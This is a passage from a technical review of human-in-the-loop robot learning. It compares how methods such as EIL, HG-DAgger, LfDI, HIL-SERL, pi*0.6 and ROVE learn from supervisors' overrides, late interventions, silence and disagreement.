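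Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the expert takes over. They used a simulated expert with its own scoring rule, because a person could not adjust the threshold for taking over so exactly. After 200 steps of driving, policies did best with a threshold in the middle of the range. An expert that took over at the slightest error kept the policy out of situations it needed to learn about, and had to do much of the driving. An expert that almost never took over provided neither corrections nor demonstrations.

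In another test, which used a car-racing game, the expert was a neural network that scored similar-looking situations very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then stopped improving. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because nearly identical state-action pairs kept ending up in opposite sets. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice supervisor might have a similar effect. However, the same network decided when to take over and supplied the recoveries, so the test does not separate the effects of badly timed interventions from those of bad driving.

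### When the override comes late

EIL requires knowing how long before the override the mistake began. Suppose a car begins to veer off the road 40 steps before the supervisor reacts. With a 15-step window, EIL labels the last 15 steps of the drift as bad but wrongly labels the first 25 as good enough. A 60-step window would cover the whole drift but also label 20 harmless steps as bad. HG-DAgger avoids these labeling errors, but the human's steps show only how to avoid a crash at the last moment, not how to stay on the road.

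Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much late overrides hurt learning in a simulated humanoid balancing task. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data with different delays. The average reward was 4,165 with prompt overrides, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. Late overrides provide more varied recoveries, but this did not make up for the missing demonstrations of how to avoid trouble.

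Their method, LfDI, asks the supervisor to say afterwards how late each override was, on a scale of four:

1. The policy had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake that would soon have led to a crash, or had missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had crashed already, or the human could no longer prevent it.

LfDI uses these answers to compare stretches of driving. It assumes that supervisors take over when the errors in a recent stretch add up to more than they tolerate, and that a later override means a higher tolerance. A stretch that ended in a level 3 override must then contain more error than a stretch without an override under a supervisor working at level 2. But LfDI cannot compare a stretch that ended in a level 1 override with a stretch without an override at level 3, because the more tolerant supervisor might have ignored the same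 small mistake.

The method learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step from many such pairs. It again assumes noisy rationality, so the log odds that one stretch is worse than another equal the difference between their total costs. An action that often occurs before overrides and rarely in stretches without them ends up with a high cost, even though no single comparison identifies the step at fault. LfDI also adds random noise to the human's actions and trains the cost to match the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the human's actions where they exist and to keep the cost low everywhere.

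People supervised the policies in three simulated driving tasks. An attempt ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Motorway: distance | Motorway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% |
| Human comparisons of recordings | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% |
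| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% |

At a junction, LfDI completed about as many turns as HG-DAgger (51% versus 52%), and somewhat fewer of its attempts ended early (40% versus 45%). Its clearest advantage was on the motorway, where it had more than 2,200 overrides to learn from. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' answers with the level of delay they had planned for each run, the distance fell from 928 to 706, still well above the other methods' distances.

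EIL's motorway result is weaker evidence against EIL than it looks, because the tested version had no examples of bad driving to learn from. Neither a short nor a long window of bad steps worked well, so this version marked only the steps outside a 30-step window as good and marked nothing as bad. It drove fastest of all and never finished a run. LfDI's comparisons were not enough by themselves either, since 99% of its runs ended early without the training on noisy human actions.

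The supervisors' delays arose naturally. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

### Adding a measure of success

A policy that only copies recoveries is unlikely to become better than the person who provides them. *Sirius*, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), went beyond plain copying by weighting recorded actions according to the overrides, while the robot was already at work. For example, if a person supplied 100 of 1,000 recorded steps, a weight of 9 would give those steps as much total influence as the other 900. However, the training was still behaviour cloning, and a person had to monitor the robot constantly.

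Reinforcement learning can improve on the human's actions, because it scores actions by a reward that does not depend on the human's skill. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, which are used to train a network to recognise success from camera images. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, receives a reward of 1 when the network detects success, and learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action.

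In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot practice and takes over when it gets stuck or seems about to fail. The system keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another, and draws half of every training batch from each. Overrides go into both stores, so the system trains on them more often than on the robot's other steps. The policy can still learn to prefer an action the robot discovered if it leads to more reward than the human's.

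Speed shows how this can work. The method discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, success after 100 steps is worth $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ and success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. The robot therefore gains from being quicker, even if no human ever demonstrated the quicker way. Luo and colleagues compared the system with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human data. Some of the results were:

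| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, cloning | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
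| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |

An operator must attend the whole training session, although overrides become rarer as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and then let the robot explore. If the operator often takes over and finishes the task, the system overestimates how promising the earlier situations were, especially early in training. For example, when a nut is wedged against the peg, a person who knows how to free it may have a good chance of success while the robot has very little.

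The perfect scores may not carry over to other tasks. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested HIL-SERL on a real robot arm and measured success rates of 98% for pressing a bell, 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. HG-DAgger did worse on all three, with 64%, 26% and 12%. HIL-SERL's low scores on the harder tasks suggest that it needs tasks where the robot can reliably influence the outcome and the success detector can recognise it.

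A simpler rule is to copy an override only if it looks better than what the policy would do now. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, compare the estimated values of the recorded action and the policy's own action, and train the policy on the one with the higher value. They report 99% success in inserting a USB plug after 30 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL needed about five hours. The result needs independent confirmation. Five hours is twice as long as Luo and colleagues' system took on a similar task. Each of the six methods also has exactly the same peak success rate on the real robot as in a simulated peg task, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

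### Physical Intelligence's π*0.6

Large robot models can learn from the same mixture of practice and overrides. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a Physical Intelligence model that descends from π0 and π0.5. For each task, they trained the model on demonstrations, let it attempt the task, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and had an expert operator take over during some attempts.

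A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Its output is the value $V$, so 100 remaining steps correspond to a value of −100, and a failed attempt gets a much lower one. Every step also costs 1. The advantage of the actions taken over $N$ steps is then

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. If ten steps take the robot from 100 remaining steps to 80, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, so the robot progressed faster than expected. If 95 steps remain, the advantage is −5.

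Training uses all the recorded actions, good and bad, each paired with a short text indicating whether its advantage was above a threshold for the task. When the robot is operating, the developer gives the model the text for a positive advantage. The model can thus learn from its failures without repeating them.

Amin and colleagues always mark overrides as positive, whatever their estimated advantage. They consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts intervene with inconsistent quality because taking over is disruptive. In their view, overrides mainly fix large mistakes and cannot improve finer points such as speed, which the robot has to learn from practice. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, also marks every correction as positive.

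The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results reflect both practice and overrides, so they do not show how much the overrides contributed.

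What the robot learns also depends on what counts as success. In one version of the laundry task, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up, to test whether training could remove one particular bad habit. A criterion like this can be used even if no one can demonstrate it consistently, but someone still has to think of it and check whether it is met.

### Overrides that start badly

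Taking over a humanoid robot with fingers is especially hard. In *ROVE* (2026), from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division, an operator in motion-capture equipment has to match his body and hands to the robot's current pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or need a moment to adapt. ROVE therefore divides each record into the policy's run, an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, which starts when the operator begins to make steady progress.

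The method puts a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Since the value of a step depends on what comes after it, the penalty lowers the value of the policy's approach to failure and the human's fumbling, but not the value of the recovery that follows. Actions in the recovery are still labeled positive only if they make progress. ROVE labels only the best 30% of all actions as positive, rather than every human action.

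ROVE also estimates values optimistically. An ordinary estimate averages over what happened from a given situation, so clumsy recoveries make it look worse than it needs to be. ROVE fits an expectile instead, which gives errors on the high side a weight of $\tau$ and errors on the low side a weight of $1-\tau$. Suppose half the recoveries from a situation take 20 steps and half take 100. The average value is −60. With $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate $v$ satisfies

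$$0.9\,(-20 - v) = 0.1\,(v + 100),$$

which gives $v = -28$. A clumsy recovery then counts as worse than the situation allowed.

Over three rounds of practice and overrides, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45.0% (9 of 20 attempts) to 80.0% (16 of 20), and success at putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7% (17 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30). A policy trained by HG-DAgger on the same kind of record often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone. So copying overrides can produce a worse policy than ignoring them, at least when taking over is this difficult.

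The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker. Moving it to the start of the override appears to reduce success on the whiteboard from 80% to 50%, but that test also lengthened the period over which the method measures progress. Lengthening the period alone reduced success to 65%. The remaining drop, from 65% to 50%, is three attempts out of 20. The recordings leave out the pause in which the operator gets into position, so their length understates the operator's time.

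### Does silence mean approval?

EIL treats every step where the supervisor does not intervene as good enough, unless they take over soon afterward. It assumes only that such a step scores below the threshold, not that it is the best action. But a supervisor may also hold back because they did not notice a mistake or hoped the robot would recover, as happened in the experiments on late overrides.

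The recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues make a rough check possible. Their progress model flagged 61% of the override steps for too little progress, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the quiet steps, hardly less than the 29% of all steps. An override is strong evidence that something was wrong, but a quiet step is almost no evidence that all was well. (Some of the flagged steps may have been harmless, and waiting may have been the right decision.)

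A longer period without overrides is stronger evidence that a robot is performing acceptably, provided that the supervisor is watching. Suppose 10% of a robot's attempts contain a serious mistake and a supervisor stops 90% of the mistakes they see. If they watch all the time, about 1% of the attempts they don't interrupt contain a mistake. If they watch half the time, nearly 6% do. A developer could measure how often mistakes are missed by showing supervisors a random sample of recordings of uninterrupted attempts and asking whether they would have stepped in. The reports on these experiments don't mention such a check.

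Methods with a separate reward do not have to interpret the supervisor's silence. HIL-SERL stores the robot's steps that the supervisor did not override together with whatever reward followed, and a mistake that nobody noticed still leads to failure. But this works only for mistakes that affect the reward. If knocking the nut against the peg does not reduce the chance of success, overrides are the only evidence that someone objects to it, and a supervisor who stops paying attention stops providing that evidence.

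### When overriders and demonstrators disagree

Mo and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when overrides serve a different aim from the demonstrations. In the sandbag task, the overrider normally brought the arm back towards the path it should follow. In a second version, the overrider only steered the arm away from danger, while the demonstrations still showed how to complete the task. The success rate fell from 68% to 52% for Mo and colleagues' method, and from 66% to 30% for a rival method that partly imitates overrides.

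Their method treats an override as a preference. It stores the human's action $a_p$ together with the action $a_w$ that the policy proposed at that moment, and moves the policy closer to $a_p$ and away from $a_w$. The strength of the push aims at

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a))}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\tilde a$ is the policy's current action. As the policy's action becomes better than the human's, the push weakens. It never vanishes, however. The reward for success is 1, so if the values stay between 0 and 1, $\beta$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An override with a different aim therefore continues to pull on the policy even after it has stopped being useful for the task.

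The experiment deliberately changed the target of the overrides, but everyone presumably still agreed that the sandbag should reach its destination. A disagreement about what counts as good work could cause more trouble. Suppose the demonstrators rolled past a stop sign at 4 miles an hour in 1,000 recordings, and a stricter supervisor takes over and stops the car in 50 new recordings. A policy trained on all 1,050 with squared error learns to pass the sign at 3.8 miles an hour. The supervisor then has to intervene again, and would need a total of 3,000 recorded stops to bring the speed down to 1 mile an hour.

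EIL reacts differently if two supervisors disagree. When a lenient supervisor lets a rolling stop pass and a strict one takes over, the same pair of situation and action falls into both the good-enough and the bad set. If a share $p$ of the labels are bad, the average bounds loss is

$$(1-p)\max(0,\, Q-B) + p\,\max(0,\, B-Q),$$

which is zero only at $Q = B$, whether $p$ is 1% or 99%. A single objection is thus enough to cancel any number of silent approvals, and a single silence is enough to cancel any number of objections. The rolling stop ends up exactly on the borderline, and the imitation loss decides what the car does.

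With the labels of π*0.6, a rolling stop would probably count as positive because it saves time, and the supervisor's full stop would count as positive because it is an override. Prompting the policy with the text for a positive advantage would then produce both kinds of stop. ROVE scores recoveries by their progress, so it might label the strict supervisor's stop as negative, as if it were hesitation. A negative label makes sense when an operator is struggling with the equipment, but here it would discard the correction that the supervisor took over to make.

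A developer who sides with the strict supervisor can add the rule to the reward. π*0.6 runs at 50 steps a second and each step subtracts 1 from the reward, so a three-second stop subtracts 150. The penalty for rolling past the sign has to be larger than 150, or training will continue to favour the demonstrators' habit.
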